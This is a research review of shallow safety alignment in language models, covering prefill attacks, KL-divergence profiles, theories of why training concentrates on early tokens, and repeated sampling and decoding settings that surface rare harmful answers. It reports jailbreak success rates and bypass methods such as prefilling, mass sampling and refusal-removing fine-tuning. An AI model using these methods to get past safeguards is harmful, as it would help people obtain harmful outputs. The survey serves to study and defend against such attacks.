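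*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) refines the earlier choice of which tokens to protect during fine-tuning. It compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base assign to each token in the safety-trained model's answers to harmful questions, then uses the comparison to identify the "safety tokens" to constrain.

### Newer models

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, came closest to repeating the original measurements. On Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, they found a KL divergence from the base model of about 1.8 at the first positions of answers to HEx-PHI prompts, falling to about 0.5 at late ones. Four prefilled tokens were enough for 47.5% harmful answers. They also ran a stronger test, with the full target text as the prefill, on four models:

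| Model | Harmful answers after the full prefill |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% |

Llama-2, the oldest model, did best by a wide margin. For models of this size, these figures show no sign that developers acted on the prefill problem in the two years between Llama-2 and Qwen-3. Llama-2's 23.0% is less than half of what Qi and colleagues measured with 20 or 40 tokens, but the studies used different prefills and test sets, so their rates shouldn't be compared.

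During decoding, Bach and colleagues penalized every token that the base model preferred more strongly than the safety-trained model did, which pushed the two distributions apart at all positions. The rate of harmful continuations after four prefilled tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. So the base model's remaining preferences after a harmful start seem to drive these continuations, at least in Llama-3.1-8B.

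Other tests also found that models refuse less often when their answers begin with harmful text. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covered ordinary language models and reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A preset opening raised attack success rates 3.4-fold on average, and to as much as 95% on Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 harmful tokens, including in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, although Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer.

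One doubt about the original KL profile is that it used text written by a different model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also address this doubt in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, where Qwen3-0.6B wrote its own answers to 500 harmful prompts. They compared the model's next-token probabilities along those answers with and without an added safety instruction. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about 30. It was largest at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that introduce a title or a list. The comparison involves no base model and no safety training, so it isn't a strict replication, but it suggests that the choice between refusing and complying comes early in an answer even when only an instruction causes the refusal.

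Safety training can avoid the early peak. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision, and then a reply. After this training, the KL divergence was spread over the assessment instead of peaking at the first tokens. Even before the training, supplying the decision to refuse made every reply safe, which repeats the result of the refusal-opening test in a new format. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning models for identifying harmful intent in their reasoning and for keeping both the reasoning and the final answer safe. The divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the answer on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts.

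Both results fit the idea that the change extends about as far into a response as the text that teaches the model whether to refuse. Most of the older safety data consisted of short refusals, where the decision takes only a few words. But Sun and colleagues also taught their models a fixed routine of assessing, identifying, justifying, refusing and redirecting. Learning that routine would raise the divergence at every position, whether or not it made the model safer after a harmful start.

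### How much weight the KL profile can bear

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ but not in what way, which is a problem for the original profile as well. The chat models differ from their base models because of all their later training, and safety was only part of that training. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that a base model most often preferred in harmful contexts, they found mainly punctuation, formatting and common words. For that list they compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release. Much of the divergence at any position is therefore probably stylistic.

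Training unrelated to safety also produces a peak in change near the start of the response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics shifted two models most, on average, near the beginning of the response, with a smaller rise near the end. Individual answers varied widely, with large shifts scattered throughout. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that instruction tuning makes the distribution over the first token extremely concentrated. But on problems with checkable answers, forcing an instruction-tuned model to start with one of its less likely first tokens made little difference to its accuracy.

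That last finding matters for interpreting the safety results because a large change in the first token can have little effect on the outcome in one domain and determine it in another, even when the KL profiles look much the same. Safety is different because, in the prefill and constrained fine-tuning experiments, changing the first few tokens changed whether the answer was harmful.

The drop in the profile also makes later changes look smaller than they are. As a text goes on, the preceding words narrow down the next one, so two models that both predict it well can't differ much there, however different their training. Small divergences also add up. Suppose the divergence is 1.8 at each of the first 5 tokens and 0.5 at each of the next 195, in line with the levels that Bach and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B. The first 5 tokens then contribute 9 to the total and the others 97.5. On these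 numbers, Qi and colleagues' statement that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens is true per token but not in total. The later part of the answer has changed too, but not in a way that stops it from being harmful.

The evidence still covers a narrow range of models. The original study used two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, chosen because their safety training seemed closest to that of the leading commercial systems at the time. The KL measurements since then come mostly from open models of similar or smaller size. Drawing the same curve for a leading closed model requires next-token probabilities from both the finished model and its base, and the companies don't release the base models. Outsiders can run only the prefill half of the test on closed models, and only where the provider lets users write the start of an answer.

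## Why training concentrates on the start of the answer

The formulas for supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO cover the whole answer without favoring early tokens, yet the trained models differ most from their base models at the start. Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to derive this from how training works. In March, Young argued that nothing in training pushes the model to change tokens that come after the harm is decided. In June, Lyu and colleagues argued that a base model can already finish a refusal, so it only has to learn the first few words. Young also argued that shallow training is the optimal solution to the usual objective and that a better optimizer or a larger dataset could not deepen it. That claim can be checked because the objective has an exact solution.

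### Where the harm is decided

Young starts from the risk after a prefix. Let $R_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens, with the model writing the rest. $R_0$ is then the query risk, and $R_T$, after the last token, is the harm score of the answer itself. As the model writes, $R_t$ might jump at "Sure" and fall at "Sorry". But its average over all the tokens the model might write next equals its current value:

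$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}] = R_{t-1}.$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example. The property holds here because $R_{t-1}$ is already an average over everything that could follow.

The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Young calls the mean squared step at position $t$ the harm information of that position:

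$$I_t=\mathbb{E}\big[(R_t-R_{t-1})^2\big],\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{Harm}(y)\big).$$

In the hypothetical Model A, which rarely starts to comply but usually does harm when it does, the first token carries 90% of the harm information. In Model B, which often starts to comply but seldom does harm, the first token carries about 1%, and the rest is in the later tokens that make a compliant answer harmful.

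Young's main result connects this to the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(R_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t\mid\cdot)$ is the change in parameters that makes the token $y_t$ likelier, and the covariance runs over the candidates for the next token. Training therefore lowers the probability of tokens that lead to above-average risk and raises the others. If every candidate leads to the same risk, the covariance is zero and the position adds nothing to the gradient. To prove the formula, Young writes the harm score as $R_0$ plus all the steps and multiplies each step by each token's gradient term. After averaging, only the products from the same position remain, because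 earlier steps are already fixed when the model picks the token and later steps average to zero whichever token it picks.

Suppose a base model starts half its answers with a refusal that never leads to harm. It starts the other half compliantly, and 95% of those are harmful because the model seldom stops complying partway through. The gradient on the raw score of the compliant first token is the token's probability times the amount by which its risk of harm exceeds the average, $0.5\times(0.95-0.475)\approx 0.24$. For the later choice between continuing to comply and stopping, the gradient is $0.5\times0.95\times(1-0.95)\approx0.024$, where the 0.5 is the chance of reaching that choice. The gradient is therefore about ten times as large for the first token as for the later one.

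Young proves that $I_t$ is zero at every position after $k$ exactly when the first $k$ tokens settle the harm score, and that positions beyond this harm horizon add nothing to the gradient. More generally, the gradient at a position is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. From this Young derives that, for small $\lambda$, the KL divergence from the base model at each position grows no faster than $\lambda^2 I_t$. If harm information is concentrated in the first few tokens, the KL divergence should be too.

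The gradient formula and the horizon theorem assume only a fixed harm score and a fixed prompt. The result about KL divergence also assumes that each position has its own parameters and that $\lambda$ is small, which describes training that barely works. With $\lambda=0.1$, the exact solution would lower a base model's risk from 68.6% to only 66.4%. Real models share their parameters across all positions, so training the first tokens also changes later ones. Young's appendix accounts for this and shows that, past the horizon, such changes are uncorrelated with harm. A trained model could therefore differ from its base late in an answer without being any better at switching to a refusal. Young proposes measuring both the KL divergence and the probability of a refusal at late positions, but ran no experiments. There seems to be no published reply to the paper, and Lyu and colleagues do not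 cite it.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues comes close to a natural test of Young's theory. Their models assess a request, write a one-word decision and then reply. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the decision was correct and whether any reply followed, so the decision almost entirely determined the reward. The KL divergence caused by training peaked near the decision and faded after it, as Young's theory would predict. Training only the tokens up to the decision was also enough to change the replies. However, Ma and colleagues report that training on all the tokens made the replies more robust, even when they overwrote the decision. Training may therefore also make the tokens after the decision safer, because the model uses the same parameters to produce them.

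### What a base model already knows about refusing

Young's formula doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning on written refusals, because that loss contains no harm score. Lyu and colleagues cover this case, along with DPO. They assume that the base model has a property they call autoregressive consistency. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ in the training answers after which the base model almost always predicts the next token correctly:

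$$P_{\mathrm{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t) > 1-\epsilon \quad\text{for all } t>t_c.$$

A model learns little from a token to which it already gives a high probability. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to that token's raw score is $1-p$. That is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1% but 0.01 for one with 99%. In a refusal, the base model may give "I cannot" a low probability, but it gives the later words "fulfill your request" a high one. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient from each late token is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and that the same bound holds for both answers in a DPO pair. They then show by induction that the gradient stays small over many updates, so the model's predictions at late positions remain close to the base model's.

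The proof assumes a learning rate small enough to keep the total change in the parameters small, and its bound loosens with every update. In a long training run, the model's predictions for late tokens could drift further from the base model's than the theorem's bound. The proof also assumes that training succeeds at the early positions.

The evidence for the assumption is weaker than the formula implies. Lyu and colleagues found that next-token probabilities in base models rose after the first few tokens but stayed well below 1. They argue that even 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing, and claim support only for a "soft" version of the assumption. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the raw score is still half its maximum, so near-certainty can't fully explain why training concentrates on the start of the answer.

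The argument works better if it compares distributions instead of single tokens. Averaged over many training answers with the same beginning, the supervised gradient on the raw score of a token $v$ is

$$P_\theta(v\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t)-P_{\mathrm{data}}(v\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

These differences are small, however uncertain the next word is, if the base model already continues "I apologize, but I cannot" much as the refusals in the training data do. Any remaining differences would mostly teach the model style. The refusal-opening test supports this version of the explanation, since the base models rarely gave harmful answers after that phrase. Lyu and colleagues did not measure the gradients. Qi and colleagues found that gradients were largest on the first tokens, but they were fine-tuning a chat model to remove its refusals. Bach and colleagues also attribute the concentration on the start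 to gradients that weaken over the course of the answer, and call the result incomplete learning.

The two theories predict nearly the same thing for ordinary refusals, because the words that decide whether an answer is harmful are also the words the base model doesn't expect. The result from Ma and colleagues fits both theories, since forcing the model to decide to refuse made every reply safe before any training and left little for training to teach after that decision. The theories would make different predictions about answers that start innocently and turn harmful near the end. Young's formula puts the training pressure on the words that decide whether the answer is harmful, however late they come, while in Lyu and colleagues' account the pressure depends on how far the training answers depart from what the model expects.

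### Refusal as a state the model cannot leave

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, asked instead how far into an answer training should place its refusals. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The model fits this definition if the state is all the text it can currently see. They represent fine-tuning as a series of additions to the table of transition probabilities, each smaller than the last and each raising the chance of staying in a refusal. Their theorem gives the number of steps after which the chance of leaving a refusal falls below a chosen limit. In their example, a limit of 1% takes 65 steps.

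This describes what happens if training pushes toward refusal at a given position, but it doesn't explain why real training pushes hardest at the start. The additions can also push a probability above 1, past 1.4 in the same example, so the researchers rescale the table in their numerical experiments. They also assume that a refusal, once written, never leads to harm, but Lyu and colleagues made refusals turn harmful by inserting a short passage. Young cites the work as a proof of convergence to "harmful absorbing states", but the theorem's absorbing states, which the chain almost never leaves, are refusals.

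The experiments were small. In a simulated chain with four states, the chance of leaving the refusal state fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 over 50 updates. The researchers also fine-tuned three language models of about two billion parameters or fewer on 100 harmful instructions. This training raised the average safety score of Google's Gemma 2B from 0.35 to 0.42 with refusals at the start of the training answers, to 0.46 with refusals placed deeper, and to 0.61 when the researchers rotated the order of the phrases. The judge model had only one billion parameters, so small differences are hard to trust. The conference version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports gains from the rotation in six models.

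Kao and colleagues also found that three models trained with refusals only at the start of the answer were safer as a group than a single Qwen model trained with refusals deeper in the answer. Running several models for each request might help a company that can afford it, but it wouldn't make any one model better at stopping a harmful answer it had already begun.

### The exact optimum

Young's claim that shallow training is optimal concerns the objective that adds $\lambda$ times the expected harm to the KL divergence from the base model. To find its best solution, suppose that training could choose any distribution $P$ over answers to a prompt. Writing out both terms as one sum gives

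$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{base}})=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\mathrm{Harm}(y)}}.$$

Now define

$$P^*(y)=\frac{P_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\mathrm{Harm}(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}P_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\mathrm{Harm}(y)}.$$

The sum then equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*)-\log Z$. The second term doesn't depend on $P$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $P=P^*$. The optimal distribution is therefore the base model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{-\lambda\mathrm{Harm}(y)}$ and rescaled to sum to 1. DPO is built on the same solution, and Young uses a solution of this form for the recovery penalty, a proposed addition to the objective.

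If every answer is either harmful or harmless, the formula multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{-\lambda}$. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. With $\lambda=10$, a value chosen for illustration, the odds fall to about 0.0001, so about one answer in 10,000 would still be harmful even after perfect training.

The formula also determines what the optimal model does after a prefix $z$. Fixing the prefix only changes the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so the odds again shrink by the same factor:

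$$\frac{R^*(x\mid z)}{1-R^*(x\mid z)}=e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{R_{\mathrm{base}}(x\mid z)}{1-R_{\mathrm{base}}(x\mid z)}.$$

The table gives the results for two values of $\lambda$. They follow from the formula and are not measurements of any model.

| Base model's risk after the prefix | Optimal risk, $\lambda=5$ | Optimal risk, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| 68.6% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
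| 95% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% |
| 100% (harm already settled) | 100% | 100% |

With $\lambda=10$, the optimal model's risk would be below 0.1% even after a prefix from which the base model does harm 95% of the time. The optimal model can't reduce the risk only in the last row, because every continuation there has the same harm score. The factor $e^{-\lambda}$ therefore cancels out, and the optimal model continues exactly as the base model would.

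### Is shallow training optimal?

Young is therefore right about everything past the harm horizon, where the objective gives no reason to change anything. Young also applies the argument to prefill attacks, saying that the supplied tokens cover the horizon and leave the model where it had no training signal. This is wrong for a harmless opening like "Sure, here is", because the model could still stop, refuse or give useless generalities, and the answer would count as harmless. A model that exactly optimized the objective would usually do one of these things.

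The earlier example shows how much the two solutions differ. The base model complies half the time, 95% of its compliant starts lead to harmful answers, and its refusals are always safe. The middle column shows the best result training can reach with $\lambda=10$ if it changes only the first token.

| | Base model | Only the first token changed | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a compliant start | 50% | 0.0075% | 4.8% |
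| Risk after a compliant start | 95% | 95% | 0.09% |
| Query risk | 47.5% | 0.007% | 0.004% |
| Value of the objective (lower is better) | 4.75 | 0.693 | 0.644 |

The exact optimum resembles Model B more than Model A. It still starts to comply in about one in 20 answers, because changing the later part of those answers adds less KL divergence than eliminating compliant openings altogether. The shallow solution almost never starts to comply, but when it does, it is as dangerous as the base model.

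Yet the shallow solution achieves nearly 99% of the possible improvement in the objective. Once training has found it, learning to recover after a harmful start adds very little. This is probably the strongest argument for Young's position, since a shallow change can be almost optimal under the training objective and still be far from optimal after a prefill. Even in the exact optimum, about 78% of the KL divergence on the model's own answers falls on the first token. A peak there therefore doesn't prove that the change is shallow unless researchers also examine the model's predictions along harmful text, as Qi and colleagues did.

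We can use the odds formula to check whether a real model is near the optimum. If it is, training should divide the odds of harm for a given prompt by the same factor with or without a prefill, as long as the prefill doesn't already determine whether the answer is harmful. Qi and colleagues found no harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 instructions without a prefill. The base model's risk was 68.6%, so if the chat model's true risk was about one in 330, training had divided the odds by roughly 720. After five prefilled tokens the chat model's risk was 42.1%. For the factor to be the same, the base model's risk would have to rise to 99.8%, which seems very unlikely after five tokens.

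The calculation is rough because it applies a formula for single prompts to averages over many. The sampling settings also removed unlikely openings, which may have hidden much of the chat model's risk. If the true query risk was 10%, the factor would be only about 20, and a base risk of about 94% after the prefill would match the measured 42.1%. A proper test would measure both models' query risk and their risk after the same prefix, using the same prompts and unmodified sampling.

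If real models do fall short of the optimum, the most likely reason is that training rarely visits the states in which they fail. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats writing as a sequence of decisions, where the current state is the prompt plus the answer so far. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of the early Llama models, each prompt has about $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token openings. Training visits the ones the model tends to write, and the model has to generalize to the rest. Zhang and colleagues similarly observed that repeated use concentrates safety in the markers that open the assistant's turn. Every training answer starts from those markers, but hardly any include the middle of a compliant reply to a harmful request.

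The covariance formula shows how this can happen while the gradient is still above zero. In the example, the pressure to switch to refusing after a compliant start is proportional to the probability of a compliant start. The pressure on the first token is 10 to 20 times stronger, so compliant starts become rare before the model has learned much about what to do after them. By the time only one answer in 1,000 starts compliantly, the pressure to switch has fallen 500-fold.

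A short-sighted reward model could have the same effect. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied the first few tokens of refusals), found that the signal separating preferred answers from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such data might mark an answer as harmful as soon as it begins with "Sure", whatever follows. Young's paper lists this possibility as a limitation, noting that a reward model may have a harm horizon of its own. In that case the opening would determine the score, and even perfect training would leave the continuation as it was in the base model.

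Researchers could tell the two causes apart by giving the reward model answers that start compliantly and then refuse. If it scores them as safe, the reward is sound and the language model needs practice continuing from compliant starts, which both Young's recovery penalty and Lyu and colleagues' training method would provide. If it scores them as harmful, more practice under the same reward would not teach the language model to refuse after it has started to comply.

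## Harmful answers that remain possible but unlikely

A safety test that draws one answer per request will almost certainly miss a harmful answer that the model gives only once in several thousand attempts. To find such answers, Angell and colleagues gave five open models the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. For each request, they took one greedy answer from each model and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge scored as harmful.

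| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is one request and 17.9% is 56. Olmo 3 came out in 2025 and the other four models in 2024. Olmo 3 did best, but the five models also differ in size and training data, so these results can't establish a trend. None of the models writes out its reasoning before answering.

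The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With 100 samples for each of 100 requests, Qwen gave a harmful answer to 17% of the requests and Llama to 11%. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 Llama's rate was ten percentage points higher. Small tests mostly find the requests on which a model fails often. Qwen seems to have more of these, while Llama seems to have more requests on which it fails rarely. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) also found that safety rankings can change when testers sample answers instead of using greedy decoding.

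### How risk adds up over many samples

If a request has query risk $r$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

| Query risk | 1 sample | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
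| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The results for 10,000 samples are therefore roughly the share of requests with a risk above one in 10,000. The imaginary Model A, with a query risk of 0.0009, passes the greedy test but would almost certainly give a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 samples. About 770 samples would give an even chance of seeing one.

The formula works for one request at a time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) warns that using the average risk across requests generally gives the wrong result. Suppose one request in 1,000 has a risk of 0.5 per sample and the others have none. The average risk is 0.0005, so after 10,000 samples per request the formula would predict a harmful answer to 99.3% of requests, when the true figure is 0.1%.

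In real models, the risk also varies widely between requests. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of requests within 100 samples. If every request had the same risk, that share would have reached 99% within 10,000 samples, but Angell and colleagues measured 27.1%. A few requests must therefore carry a substantial risk, while many carry a risk well below one in 10,000.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found a similar rise on four other sets of harmful requests. These are their results for 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, at temperature 1:

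| Model | 16 samples | 64 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 29% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26% | 60% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 15% | 56% |

These shares are much higher than those in the StrongREJECT test. Qwen2.5-7B reached 98% with a tenth of the samples that gave 63.9% there. Hajra and colleagues added a fixed piece of random text to every request to make the answers more varied, which may have weakened the refusals and caused part of the gap. They also used a different judge and report no human check of its decisions. The table is better evidence of how the shares grow with more samples than of how risky the models are in normal use.

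Hajra and colleagues also tried to find harmful answers without finishing so many samples. They generated 1,024 short beginnings of answers, repeatedly kept those that were probable but differed most in meaning, and completed 64. Across four models and four benchmarks, these 64 answers included a harmful one for 96% of requests, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples. The selection used no harm judge, so the result suggests that a model's rare harmful answers differ in meaning from its usual refusals. But the selected answers aren't random draws, so 96% is not the chance that a user would see a harmful answer in 64 attempts.

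### What temperature and top-p do to the tail

In 2023, Huang and colleagues got models to answer harmful requests just by searching over decoding settings, as Angell and colleagues recount. Later models are also sensitive to these settings. When Hajra and colleagues drew 64 samples per request from Qwen2.5-7B, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose with both temperature and top-p.

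Raising the temperature to 2 makes Model A's compliant starts about 31 times as common, and lowering it to 0.5 makes them about 1,000 times rarer. The table applies each temperature to the first token only and keeps the risk of a harmful answer after a compliant start at 0.9.

| Setting | Chance of a compliant start | Query risk | Samples for an even chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
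| Temperature 2 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 25 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 770 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 15,000 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 770,000 |
| Top-p 0.95 at temperature 1 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Top-p at 0.95 removes Model A's compliant start because the refusing start alone has more than 95% of the probability. This eliminates the harmful tail because Model A can turn harmful only at its first token. A provider may not get the same result with a real model, whose answers have hundreds of positions where they might turn harmful. Top-p at 0.95 keeps any token with a probability above 5%, and it keeps much rarer ones at positions with many plausible tokens.

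Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that such later turns happen. They sampled 100 answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, for each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests. They used a temperature of 0.8, top-p of 0.9 and top-k of 40, which together remove most rare tokens. By their own informal reading, about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. In an earlier test with one answer per request, none of their three judges flagged any answer as harmful.

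A higher temperature doesn't always make a model more harmful on average. *The Instability of Safety* tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 876 harmful requests, with five runs at each temperature. The judge's verdict changed between runs for 7.8% of requests with greedy decoding and 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. The paper suggests that answers at higher temperatures may be less coherent and so fail to address the request.

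Another likely reason is that raising the temperature makes the model less likely to do what it usually does with a request, whether that is to refuse or to comply. Requests for copyrighted text, which the models often granted, were also by far the least stable group in that test. The average compliance rate can therefore fall while more requests get an occasional harmful answer.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that tests using greedy decoding underestimate the risk from unlikely answers. They also argue that deterministic decoding makes an exploit reliably reproducible once someone has found it. If the greedy answer to a prompt is harmful, everyone who uses the same wording gets that answer.

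### How many of these answers are really harmful?

All these counts depend on a judge, and even a very accurate judge makes mistakes over 10,000 answers. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000. The chance of at least one false flag for a request is then

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

A perfectly safe model would thus appear to answer 63% of the requests harmfully, which is almost exactly the rate reported for Qwen2.5-7B. This is the most serious objection to the repeated-sampling results. Angell and colleagues used a published judge and counted only its two highest scores as harmful. They acknowledge as a limitation that such judges can be wrong, but they report no human check of the flagged answers.

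The data rule out the simplest version of the objection. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 whatever the request or model, Olmo-3-7B would have reached at least 63% too, but it reached only 17.9%. Even if every flag for Olmo were a mistake, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. An error rate of one in 10,000 would also produce flags for only 1% of requests after 100 samples, whereas Qwen had 17%, Llama-3.1-8B 11% and Phi-4 5%.

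But errors may be more frequent for some models and requests than for others. A long answer that discusses a crime without helping anyone commit it is harder to judge than a plain refusal. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels on two sets of answers to adversarial prompts. The most accurate method still wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attempts in one set and 3.9% in the other, which contained no refusals. StrongREJECT's written scoring rules came second overall, but Mu applied them with a general-purpose model instead of the fine-tuned judge that Angell and colleagues used.

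*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined that fine-tuned judge. Human raters read 6,642 answers that it had flagged as harmful (scored above 0.5) and found 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) Most of these answers came from adversarial attacks, which can distort a model's text and confuse the judge. But the paper found that false flags particularly inflated the measured success of one attack, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Drawing 10,000 plain samples gives a judge just as many chances to make a mistake.

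If 22% of flags were also correct in the StrongREJECT test, a request with one flagged answer would probably have no harmful ones. With ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one was harmful would be $1-0.78^{10}$, or about 92%, if the judge's errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request is likely to wrongly flag similar ones. It would still help to know how many requests had only one or two flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting the request as a failure.

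Nguyen and colleagues provide the best check on plain requests, because they applied several judges to repeated answers and also read answers themselves:

| How they judged the answers | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 100 |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase found | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

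Checking only for refusal phrases more than doubled the apparent failure rate, partly because some answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The model that followed StrongREJECT's rules produced a failure rate close to the human reader's, and the two agreed on most individual cases. But the human reader had no written criteria, and the test covered only 50 requests and one old model.

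A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, this happened in 0.44% of pairs of word-for-word identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge ran at its default temperature, so its own sampling probably caused some of this inconsistency. The rates differ so much between the two models that a correction measured on one model's answers can't safely be applied to another's.

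Sampling produces rare harmful answers to many requests that the model refuses under greedy decoding. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74% of requests had a flagged answer, but the share with a truly harmful one could be considerably lower.

### Did training miss the tail or shrink it?

Hajra and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses harmful answers without eliminating them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the same, but only as a hypothesis. Neither claim establishes how much training changed the distribution, because a harmful answer that now appears once in 10,000 samples may have been very common before.

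The greedy and sampled results together show that safety training changed far more than the most likely answer. In 100 samples per request, Phi-4 gave no flagged answer to 95% of the requests, and Llama-3.1-8B gave none to 89%. For most requests, the total probability of all harmful answers must therefore be no more than a few percent. If training had changed only the most likely answer, harmful answers would still have much of the remaining probability and would appear within a few samples.

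Even ideal training would leave some harmful answers possible, and 10,000 samples could reveal them. At the exact optimum of Young's objective with $\lambda=10$, a request that the base model answers harmfully 68.6% of the time would still have about a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer per sample. With 10,000 samples per request, about 63% of such requests would get at least one harmful answer. The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are therefore compatible with training that reduced harmful answers everywhere by a large factor.

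Angell and colleagues measured neither the base models nor the risk after an answer begins harmfully, so their results are equally compatible with Model A, whose risk is low only because it rarely starts to comply.

### When one harmful answer in thousands matters

A one-in-5,000 chance of a harmful answer to a single request matters most when the answer could harm the person asking, such as someone in crisis who asks about self-harm. *The Instability of Safety* found that self-harm requests were its most stable category, which is mildly reassuring. But it included only 15 such requests, and 20 runs per model are too few to reveal a risk of one in 5,000.

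At the same risk per attempt, a person who keeps asking needs about 3,500 attempts for an even chance of getting a harmful answer. A simple program could make them, but it would also have to pick out the one useful answer from thousands. Providers can also limit requests and close accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Nobody can impose such limits on an open model, but someone with the model's parameters has faster methods than repeated sampling, such as a prefill or a few steps of fine-tuning.

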